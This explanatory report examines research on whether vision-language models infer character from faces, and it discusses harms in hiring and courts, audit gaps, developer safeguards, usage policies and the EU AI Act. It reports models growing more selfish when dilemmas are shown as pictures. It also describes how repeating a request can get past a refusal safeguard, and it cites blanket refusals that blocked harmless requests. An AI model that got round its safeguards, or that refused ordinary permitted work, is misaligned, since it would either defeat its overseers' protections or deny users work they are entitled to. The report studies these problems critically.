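The pictures in this experiment contain much more than faces. Sun and colleagues labelled six features in every picture and estimated how much each one changed the ratings and the amounts asked for, with the other five held constant:

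| Feature | Share of characters | Students' rating | GPT-4o's rating | GPT-4o's demand | Haiku's demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon or claws | 59% | +1.00 | +1.65 | +$1.35 | +$2.26 |
| Covered face | 19% | +0.95 | +1.54 | +$0.69 | +$0.45 |
| Black clothes | 11% | +0.79 | +0.97 | +$2.03 | +$2.99 |
| Visible teeth | 9% | +1.51 | +2.11 | +$2.74 | +$5.80 |
| White clothes | 6% | −0.47 | −1.10 | −$0.64 | −$1.49 |
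| Smile | 5% | −1.39 | −1.53 | −$1.54 | −$0.10 |

Nearly three in five characters hold a weapon or have claws, and nearly one in five has no visible face. The six features do not include a low brow or a heavy jaw, the kind of fixed facial features that physiognomists claimed to read. They do include teeth and smiles, but these are expressions or, on a monster, fangs.

A weapon is also a reasonable guide to a fictional character. The artist included it to show the viewer what part the figure plays, and a model that makes a black knight greedy is following the conventions of the genre. The dialogue also reads like genre fiction, with the knight calling its opponent "Goblin" and the goblin addressing the knight as "armored foe".

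The demands suggest that GPT-4o responded to the type of character as well as to how aggressive it looked. Black clothes raised a character's demand by about $2.10 for each point they added to its aggressiveness rating, compared with $0.80 for weapons and $0.45 for covered faces. These amounts would be the same if only aggressiveness mattered. GPT-4o may have associated black clothes with villains who want money and full helmets with guards who don't. But these comparisons are between different pictures, and characters in black may differ from the rest in ways that nobody labelled.

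The prompt encouraged this kind of acting by telling the models to be the character and to consider its traits. Sun and colleagues warn that models can become more aggressive towards milder opponents "without any instructions", which is true in that nobody told them to be aggressive. A model that follows the prompt is acting on a trait in the sense set out at the start, but it does so with the user's permission and on behalf of a fictional character.

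GPT-4o's reaction to its opponent's picture is more relevant to how a model might treat a stranger, because the prompt asked it to attend only to its own character. But the model may have reacted to the opponent's role in the story rather than its face, since a goblin has good reason to be careful around a knight. To test this, researchers could put the same ordinary clothes on every character and change only the face, using morphs from the trustworthiness or dominance scales. They could also replace each picture with a phrase such as "a knight in black armour with a sword". If the phrase had the same effect, the face would have added nothing.

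No replication on newer models appears to exist, although GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku are several generations old. The original experiments cost less than $3,000 in fees, so repeating them would be affordable.

### Testing trust instead of aggression

Psychologists use a trust game to measure whether someone thinks another player is honest, because the amount a person demands in an ultimatum game is a poor measure of this. In a trust game, an investor decides how much money to give a partner, the experimenter multiplies it by three or four, and the partner decides how much to give back. Earlier work cited in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025) found that people risk more money when the partner has a more trustworthy-looking face.

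*Social Priors* (2026) had language models play this game with $10, against partners described only in words, and separately asked them to predict how much they would get back if they sent the full amount. One model, OLMo, sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 after "prosocial" training and $1.10 after "antisocial" training, but predicted a slightly lower return after the prosocial training ($12.60 against $13.20). Asking the same two questions with portraits added would show whether a model predicts that a low-browed partner will cheat, and whether it sends less for that reason.

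Asking a model directly what it thinks of its user would probably not work. When *Artificial Impressions* gave three small models a user's message and had the user ask "What is your impression of *me*?", their answers about warmth were no better than chance, because they nearly always replied favourably. When asked about the author of the same text as a third party, the best model was right 81% of the time. The impressions recovered from the models' internal activations also predicted the quality of their replies to users. A model that sees its user's photograph could behave the same way.

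### The same persona in words and in a picture

Unlike Sun and colleagues' study, *A Thousand Words or An Image* (Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar, 2025) compares pictures with descriptions, though for everyday facts instead of character. It uses 40 invented people, each with an age, gender, occupation and city, such as a 35-year-old male chef from Paris. An image generator drew each person at work, and GPT-4o mini described the drawing in a paragraph.

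Five models then took on each persona in four forms: the paragraph, the picture, the picture with the one-line summary beside it, and the picture with that line printed underneath as part of the image. They answered 60 questions about the persona's age, job and home. Half of these were direct and half described a situation, such as choosing songs from one's graduation years for a school reunion. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, itself one of the five, graded the answers on a five-point scale. These are the grades for consistency with the persona:

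| Model | Paragraph | Picture | Picture, line beside it | Picture, line printed on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.44 | 3.03 | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.98 | 2.97 | 2.98 | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.79 | 1.90 | 2.16 | 2.55 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 2.99 | 1.08 | 1.63 | 1.43 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.38 | 2.77 | 2.33 | 3.59 |

Broomfield and colleagues conclude that models often overlook details of a persona given as an image. On consistency, this is clearest for the two Llama models, though frequent refusals to answer also lowered the larger one's grades. GPT-4o mini did equally well with the pictures and with its own descriptions of them, while Pixtral did better with the pictures.

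The paragraph's advantage was clearer in style of speech, where it beat the picture in all five models (2.07 against 1.51 for GPT-4o). A paragraph gives the model some phrases to build on, but a drawing of a chef doesn't show how the chef talks.

When GPT-4o compared the answers side by side, it chose the paragraph version over the picture version in at least 98% of cases for each of the four models. These figures overstate how decisive the result is. When judging its own answers, GPT-4o chose the paragraph over all three picture versions 98.75% of the time, although the version with the printed line had the higher grade for consistency. Answers based on the paragraph also used about a third more distinct words than those based on the picture, so GPT-4o may have been rewarding richer writing. In a small check, nine people also favored the paragraph, but by a smaller margin, with scores of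 3.25 for the paragraph and between 2.71 and 2.84 for the other three versions.

These findings don't contradict the results with fantasy characters. Fierceness is easy to see in a picture, and a player can show it with a single number. The questions here required facts such as the name of a chef's home town, which are hard to get from a picture. A model may therefore notice that a portrait looks menacing but miss most of the rest. But none of the 60 questions concerned honesty or kindness, and Broomfield and colleagues left out questions about gender because they would have invited stereotypes.

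### Moral dilemmas shown as pictures

A picture might also affect a model's own moral decisions, whatever role it is playing. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 84,240 versions of 23 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Six models answered yes or no to each dilemma in three forms. In the first, they read a short text. In the second, they captioned a picture, copied out the text printed in it, and decided from those words. In the third, they decided from the picture, which looks like a scene from a simple video game and has the dilemma printed in it. If the caption and the picture lead to different decisions, the cause is more likely to be the visual form than the detail the picture adds to the short text.

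With text, most models became more willing to act as the number of people saved rose. Llama 3.2 90B agreed to act about 10% of the time when ten people would die to save one, and about 60% of the time when one would die to save ten. With pictures, it agreed 30% to 35% of the time, regardless of the numbers. LLaVA 1.6 went from almost always refusing to sacrifice anyone to almost always agreeing. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed sensitive to the numbers in all three forms.

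Some models also made more selfish choices. When an action would benefit LLaVA, its odds of choosing that action fell by about 16% with text and rose by about 58% with pictures.

Yang and colleagues also tested who the models would save. With text, the models strongly favoured people over animals and civilians over criminals, but with pictures most of these preferences shrank towards zero. In another analysis, which used a set of trolley dilemmas, the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions that depended on who the characters were rose from 58% with captions to 95% with pictures. This share can rise even as the preferences weaken. If a model stops considering how many lives are at stake, its reactions to the characters account for more of its decisions, even if those reactions are weak.

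Yang and colleagues think that pictures set off quick, intuitive responses that bypass what models learned from safety training on text. Reading errors may also explain part of the effect, because the models had to read the dilemma from the image. The paper reports reading accuracy above 95% for every model, but its detailed results show 92% for GPT-4o mini overall and 67% on the trolley set, partly because it sometimes refused to copy the text. The paper also cites a steep drop in Gemini's refusals as evidence of bypassed safeguards, but Gemini refused only about 1% of the text versions.

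A more basic limit is that the study doesn't show that a face can change a moral decision, only that a picture can. Its figures are tiny pixel drawings with almost no facial features, and a figure is a "criminal" because the scenario assigns him that role.

A picture should sometimes change the decision, because it may show that an action described in text is harmless or worse than it sounds. *MM-SCALE* (2026) therefore records, for each pair of an image and a scenario, how acceptable people found the action and whether they relied on the text, the image or both. Researchers could use such labels to identify cases where a model condemns someone because of the picture but people based their judgment on the text.

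### Portraits in current role-play systems

The role-play systems published in 2026 mostly don't need to guess a character's morals from a picture, because they state those morals in writing. *AdaMARP* (2026) uses a written profile with seven parts, including "Identity & Appearance" and personality. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar profile. The agents in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026) have pictures, but their personas come from written instructions.

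In *Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine portrait and profile more closely. Their system, UniCharacter, learns to play a character from a written profile, sample dialogues and about ten pictures, and answers with both text and new images of the character. They tested it on 20 characters, including film roles, anime figures and four animals. The profile and dialogues determine how the character thinks and talks, and the pictures determine what it looks like.

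In *Through the Lens of Character* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the image is the scene the character is looking at. A botanist and a lumberjack should notice different things in the same forest, but the researchers found that a model drew on much the same visual details whichever of them it was playing. They argue that so much neutral detail weakens the role-play. Their method, CAVI, keeps the parts of the image most related to the character's written profile and tones down the rest. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score on a role-play test from 1.10 to 1.17, where 1 means as good as the reference answers. Without CAVI, GPT-5 scored 1.16 and Claude Opus 4 scored 1.23.

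A written profile leaves a model less to infer from a face, but the face may still influence how the model plays the character. Profiles have gaps, and a user may upload a portrait with nothing but a name. None of these systems was built to test what a model does in these cases, or when the profile and portrait conflict. A simple experiment would give a model one profile, of a shopkeeper who is neither especially honest nor dishonest, and pair it with a trustworthy-looking or an untrustworthy-looking morph of the same face. A customer would then ask whether a second-hand watch is genuine. If the shopkeeper lied more often with the untrustworthy-looking face, the model would have inferred the character's morals from the face rather than from cues such as a sword or black armour.

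## Harms, safeguards and law

A model that lies while playing a shopkeeper harms nobody outside the game, but a person could lose a job or their freedom if a model applied the same link between a face and dishonesty to their photograph. So far, the evidence that models make such judgments comes from laboratory experiments, not from working hiring, court or security systems, and Lehr and colleagues call for tests in real-world settings.

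### How a judgment could reach a person

These inferences could most directly cause harm in hiring. In many countries, applicants attach a portrait to their CV. If an employer uploads these CVs and asks a model for the five best candidates, the model processes the portraits along with the text, even though the employer didn't ask about faces. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) write in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* that models increasingly handle CVs with profile photographs, but they give no figures. In experiments, models have picked candidates by face, but they were given no other information.

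A court file may contain a police photograph, which a multimodal model would process when summarising the file or recommending bail. Lehr and colleagues warn about this situation. In the closest test, Basu and colleagues paired prison photographs with unrelated bail cases, so the results show what a model might do but are not evidence of any court's practice.

A model that judges people on a camera feed could also produce misleading evidence for its own judgments. Suppose a shop's system flags customers who look hostile, and guards watch them more closely. The guards will catch more of those customers' thefts and miss more of everyone else's, so the shop's records will seem to confirm that hostile-looking people are more likely to steal.

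A robot might choose whom to ask for help, or an AI agent might pick a tradesperson from a page of profile pictures. In the closest laboratory test, models chose whom to approach for directions. Each choice does little harm, but the person the robot avoids never finds out and can't complain.

In the best-documented deployment, the model describes faces rather than judging character. Be My AI used OpenAI's GPT-4V to describe photographs to blind people. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day by September 2023. Many wanted to know what people's faces looked like. If the tool calls a stranger "stern", a blind user can't check the word against the picture.

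### One bias in many places

People judge faces too, but a model with the same average bias as a recruiter could still do more harm, depending on how that bias is distributed.

Imagine applicants with an unfavourable kind of face, each of whom applies to ten employers and faces an equally qualified rival every time. On average, 60% of the decisions go against them. If ten recruiters decide independently, the chance that one applicant loses all ten is

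0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about one in 165. Now suppose all ten employers use one model that always gives the same answer about the same face, and it turns down 60% of these applicants. The average number of rejections is still six out of ten, but 60% of the applicants now lose everywhere and the rest never lose.

Real cases fall somewhere between the two. Recruiters partly agree about faces, and employers who use the same model have different vacancies, instructions and rivals. But about half of the variation in human impressions comes from differences between observers, so an applicant has a fair chance of meeting someone who likes their face. Models may vary less. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude come from three different companies, but all favoured the same competent-looking faces, so an employer who changed supplier might well keep the bias.

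One advantage of a shared bias is that developers can find it with a single test and perhaps remove it with a single update, which nobody can do with the biases of ten thousand recruiters.

### What an audit by race and gender can miss

Anti-discrimination rules usually protect listed characteristics, such as race, sex, religion and disability. A scar or facial paralysis may count as a disability in some countries, but low eyebrows don't. Auditors who compare selection rates by race and gender can therefore miss a bias against a type of face.

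Suppose that a model shortlists 30% of applicants with low brows and 70% of other applicants, and that half the men and half the women have low brows. It then shortlists 50% of both men and women. An audit by gender would find no difference, even though the shortlisting rate is 40 percentage points lower for applicants with low brows.

If 70% of the men and 30% of the women have low brows, the rates become

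men: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42%

women: 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 58%

The audit now finds a 16-point gap and attributes it to gender. A developer could close that gap by raising every man's score, but people with low brows would still score worse than others of the same gender. An auditor could measure the bias against low brows directly by submitting the same application twice with two morphs of one face. The auditor would also not need to classify real applicants' faces.

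Employers turn people down for many silly reasons, and the law can't list them all. These reasons usually differ from one employer to the next, so they partly cancel out over a career. A preference for certain looks built into widely used software would not cancel out, because it would count against the same people at many employers. It would also penalise them for something they didn't choose and that is almost no guide to their honesty.

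### When a human-like impression is useful

Some people have good reason to ask a model how viewers will judge a face. A candidate for office may want to know which of two portraits voters will find warmer, a defence lawyer may want to anticipate a jury's prejudice, and a psychologist may want to screen pictures before an experiment. It would not help them if the model refused, or replied, correctly, that faces reveal little about character, because they are asking about viewers' impressions.

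Using a model to predict how viewers will react to a picture of someone is easiest to defend when the user is the person pictured or has that person's permission, and when nobody makes a decision about the person based on the answer. The answer should also specify whose reaction is being predicted, as in "many viewers would find this expression unfriendly" instead of "this man is unfriendly". Even the more careful wording can still do harm if an employer takes it to mean that the man is unfriendly.

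ChatGPT's attractiveness ratings of single faces accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in average human ratings, so a politician who relied on such a model would often get poor advice.

### What developers trained models to refuse

OpenAI identified this problem before it released GPT-4V. Its 2023 system card, which describes the model's risks and the company's tests, defines an ungrounded inference as one that the information in the image or text doesn't justify. Its examples are "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?". Outside testers had found that early versions often produced stereotypes when they had to choose between options and explain the choice.

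OpenAI took examples from this testing, had people review them, and trained the model to decline. The model was supposed to say that it couldn't help when asked about a pictured person's personality type. After training, it refused 100% of such requests in OpenAI's internal tests. In the card, OpenAI calls blanket refusal "a conservative approach" and hopes later models will answer questions about people in low-risk contexts.

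OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) applied the same idea to voices. GPT-4o was meant to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence, personality or criminal history. It could name an accent, which a listener can plausibly hear, if it hedged. The share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one. The score combines refusals with hedged answers, so the remaining 16% could be guesses about character or needless refusals to name an accent. For images, OpenAI reported no new risks beyond those in its earlier cards.

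Yet a later version of GPT-4o repeatedly chose the more trustworthy of two faces for Lehr and colleagues. Several explanations could reconcile this with the perfect score of 2023. OpenAI's internal tests may have resembled its training examples more than they resembled the researchers' questions. The faces in the study were also visibly artificial, and GPT-4o may have treated them as less sensitive. Or OpenAI may have deliberately loosened the refusals, as it had hoped to do. The two system cards don't show which explanation is right.

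### Gaps between categories and between tasks

Lehr and colleagues argue that developers protect well-known categories such as race and gender but leave others unprotected. They consider it inefficient, and perhaps impossible, to find and fix every bias separately, and want developers to train models to be fair in general instead.

Their results fit this account, but OpenAI's documents complicate it. The ban on ungrounded inferences already covered danger and personality, whatever the person's race or gender, so the gap can't simply be an oversight. GPT-5.2 also chose "Cannot tell" for most of the questions about threat and crime that Khazaie and colleagues asked. Safeguards seem to prevent some judgments of character, at least when the question sounds alarming and the model can decline to judge.

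Sexual orientation is a well-known category that developers do protect, but in tests by Datta and colleagues the protection also depended on the task. GPT and Gemini refused to guess whether a pictured person was gay, but often redrew the person to look gay or straight on request. Gemini refused at most 0.11% of these requests in any of the three sets of faces. GPT still refused between 17% and 30% after five tries, more often for "gay" than for "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic faces than for Black and White ones. Both models also complied with most requests for faces with a "criminal record".

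GPT sometimes refused a request and then granted an identical one. Repeating a request can quickly defeat such a safeguard. If a model refused 80% of the time and each attempt were independent, it would refuse five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about two-thirds of users would get their picture within five attempts.

Any harm from this gap is less direct than harm from a model that ranks applicants, because redrawing a face is not an accusation. A real person could still be hurt if a user altered their photograph to make them look like a criminal. Datta and colleagues used computer-generated faces in their main tests to avoid this.

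### What the usage policies forbid

Developers also set rules for customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers to evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data. They also forbid predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". A company that used GPT to score applicants' faces for honesty would almost certainly break the first rule. The policies also require human review of high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, housing and law.

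The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It bars customers from using Claude to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, including arrests, sentences and early release, which would cover the bail example. Customers also may not score people on trustworthiness "without notification or their consent", so a company that told people about the score might comply with that rule. A separate ban on sorting people by biometric data lists race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation, but not character.

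For hiring, Anthropic requires that a qualified person review the model's recommendation and that the employer tell applicants AI was involved. These requirements don't cover internal summaries that aren't the final recommendation, so a recruiter could read that an applicant "comes across as guarded" without knowing that the phrase came from the portrait. For AI agents, Anthropic forbids profiles based on protected attributes or sensitive characteristics. For robots that move among people, the main policy requires both a person who can stop the machine and limits on things like speed and force that don't depend on the model. These rules protect bystanders from collisions, but they don't address which people the robot avoids.

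Human review is a weaker check here than for most errors. A reviewer who looks at the same portrait will probably form the same impression and find the model's advice sensible. Review would work better if the reviewer saw the application without the picture.

Policies also work best against customers who know they are classifying people by face. The employer with the folder of CVs never decided to do that and may not realise that a rule applies.

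### Remedies and their costs

Withholding the photograph removes the influence of the face completely, and Lehr and colleagues suggest it for high-stakes decisions. Employers lose little by doing this, because a portrait carries almost no information about how well someone will work. Software could blur portraits before the file reaches the model. Withholding images is harder in court, where a photograph may be evidence of an injury or help identify someone, and a robot needs its cameras to do its job.

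**Letting models answer "cannot tell"** helps with those that use the option. On the questions about threat and crime, GPT-5.2 usually chose it and Llama 3.2 hardly ever did. The option doesn't help when a company's software demands a ranking. Some models also choose it more often for one racial group than for another, so it can introduce a new inequality.

**Instructions to stick to the evidence** have been effective in the nearest available test, which concerned disability instead of character. Panda and colleagues had 15 models describe 200 synthetic pictures of people. Each model described every picture once with a neutral prompt, and nine more times with a prompt saying that the person might have a certain type of disability. Another model compared the descriptions and flagged claims that the picture didn't support, such as that an office worker was "struggling internally". The researchers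 then repeated the test with a prompt written to prevent such claims. The table shows the results for six of the models:

| Model | Unsupported inferences, before | After | Abstentions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 32% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 43% | 12% | 35% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 0% | 42% | 41% |
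| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 0% | 22% | 41% |

Most models made far fewer unsupported inferences without abstaining more. GPT-4o mini seems to be the exception, but its results after the change match GPT-4o's to the second decimal place on five of six measures and differ by only 0.05 points on the sixth. The researchers may have counted one model's answers under both names, in which case the rise in abstentions isn't real.

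It is uncertain whether a similar instruction would work for faces. The unsupported claims in this test came from words in the prompt, while the picture stayed the same. A phrase about disability may be easier for a model to ignore than a low brow that affects how it processes the whole portrait. The task was also an open description, which a model can always complete by listing what is visible, whereas a model that has to choose between two faces can base its choice only on how they look.

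**Training on contrasting pairs** changes the model itself. Panda and colleagues took 1,045 photographs that each showed one person and generated a neutral caption and a disability-aware one for each. Where the judging model flagged the second caption, they trained two small open models to prefer the first, with a method called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, training reduces the loss

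−log σ(β × [log(*p*(good) / *p*₀(good)) − log(*p*(bad) / *p*₀(bad))])

Here *p* is the probability the model being trained gives a caption, *p*₀ is the probability the original model gave it, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the good caption becomes more probable relative to the bad one. Panda and colleagues report larger and steadier improvements than from prompting alone. But the same judging model chose the training pairs and graded the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce captions that the judging model scores highly.

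Developers could show a model the same application twice, each time with a different morph of one face, and train it to give the same answer. Lehr and colleagues mention this kind of training as a possibility but didn't test it. Only people who can retrain the model could use it, and they would have to know which facial features to vary, so it would work best against biases that are already known. Too much of it might also make a model worse at describing expressions.

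Any remedy that makes models say less about people gives blind users less information. Testers of Be My AI wanted to know what friends, strangers and they themselves looked like, which sighted people learn at a glance. OpenAI responded by working on ways to describe faces without naming anyone. Broad refusals also blocked harmless requests. In the forum thread *GPT-4 with Vision prompts involving people*, a developer described asking the model to favour photographs of "the person with grey hair and glasses". The model declined because the pictures showed real people.

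Letting models describe visible facts but not draw inferences from them would solve the developer's problem, but only part of the blind user's. A blind person choosing a profile picture may want to know whether they look friendly in it. OpenAI's treatment of accents suggests a compromise in which the model describes the smile, says how viewers might react, and adds that this isn't evidence of character.

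### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others that it classes as high-risk. The first bans have applied since February 2025. Several of them cover practices similar to judging character from a face, but none fully covers that practice.

The EU AI Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or their personality traits, according to OpenAI's guidance for customers, *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*. A system that inferred aggression from a face and predicted violence from that alone would probably break the rule. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a developer could add an arrest record to the system's input and argue that it no longer relies on traits alone.

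The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer any characteristic on Anthropic's list. The list includes race and sexual orientation, but not honesty, aggression or competence.

Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This rule bans a system that reports that an employee looks angry, but it might not ban one that calls the same employee hostile by nature. Both systems could be responding to the same facial features, such as the eyebrows, since people tend to find a neutral face untrustworthy when it slightly resembles an angry one.

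The ban on social scoring covers scores based on people's behaviour or characteristics over a period of time, including inferred characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. It might cover a trustworthiness score that followed someone from one service to another, but probably not a single judgment of one photograph.

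The Act treats hiring as a high-risk use and allows it under conditions. Providers of hiring systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

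The Omnibus also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes them as covering intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Neither ban concerns judgments of character. A third change, reported in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), may help indirectly by widening the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That makes it easier to audit a system by race, for example, but doesn't require anyone to check for bias against certain facial features.

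According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has published draft guidelines that could clarify the boundaries of the high-risk class. These boundaries matter for the use of general chatbots, because an employer who sorts CVs with a chatbot that its developer never intended for hiring may unknowingly take on a provider's legal duties.

Until December 2027, an applicant in the EU who suspects that a model scored them lower because of their face has to rely mainly on older law. Data protection law may help them find out how the employer reached the decision. Equal-treatment law will help if they can show a link to a protected characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability, but this is hard if the model reacted to a feature such as eyebrow height.
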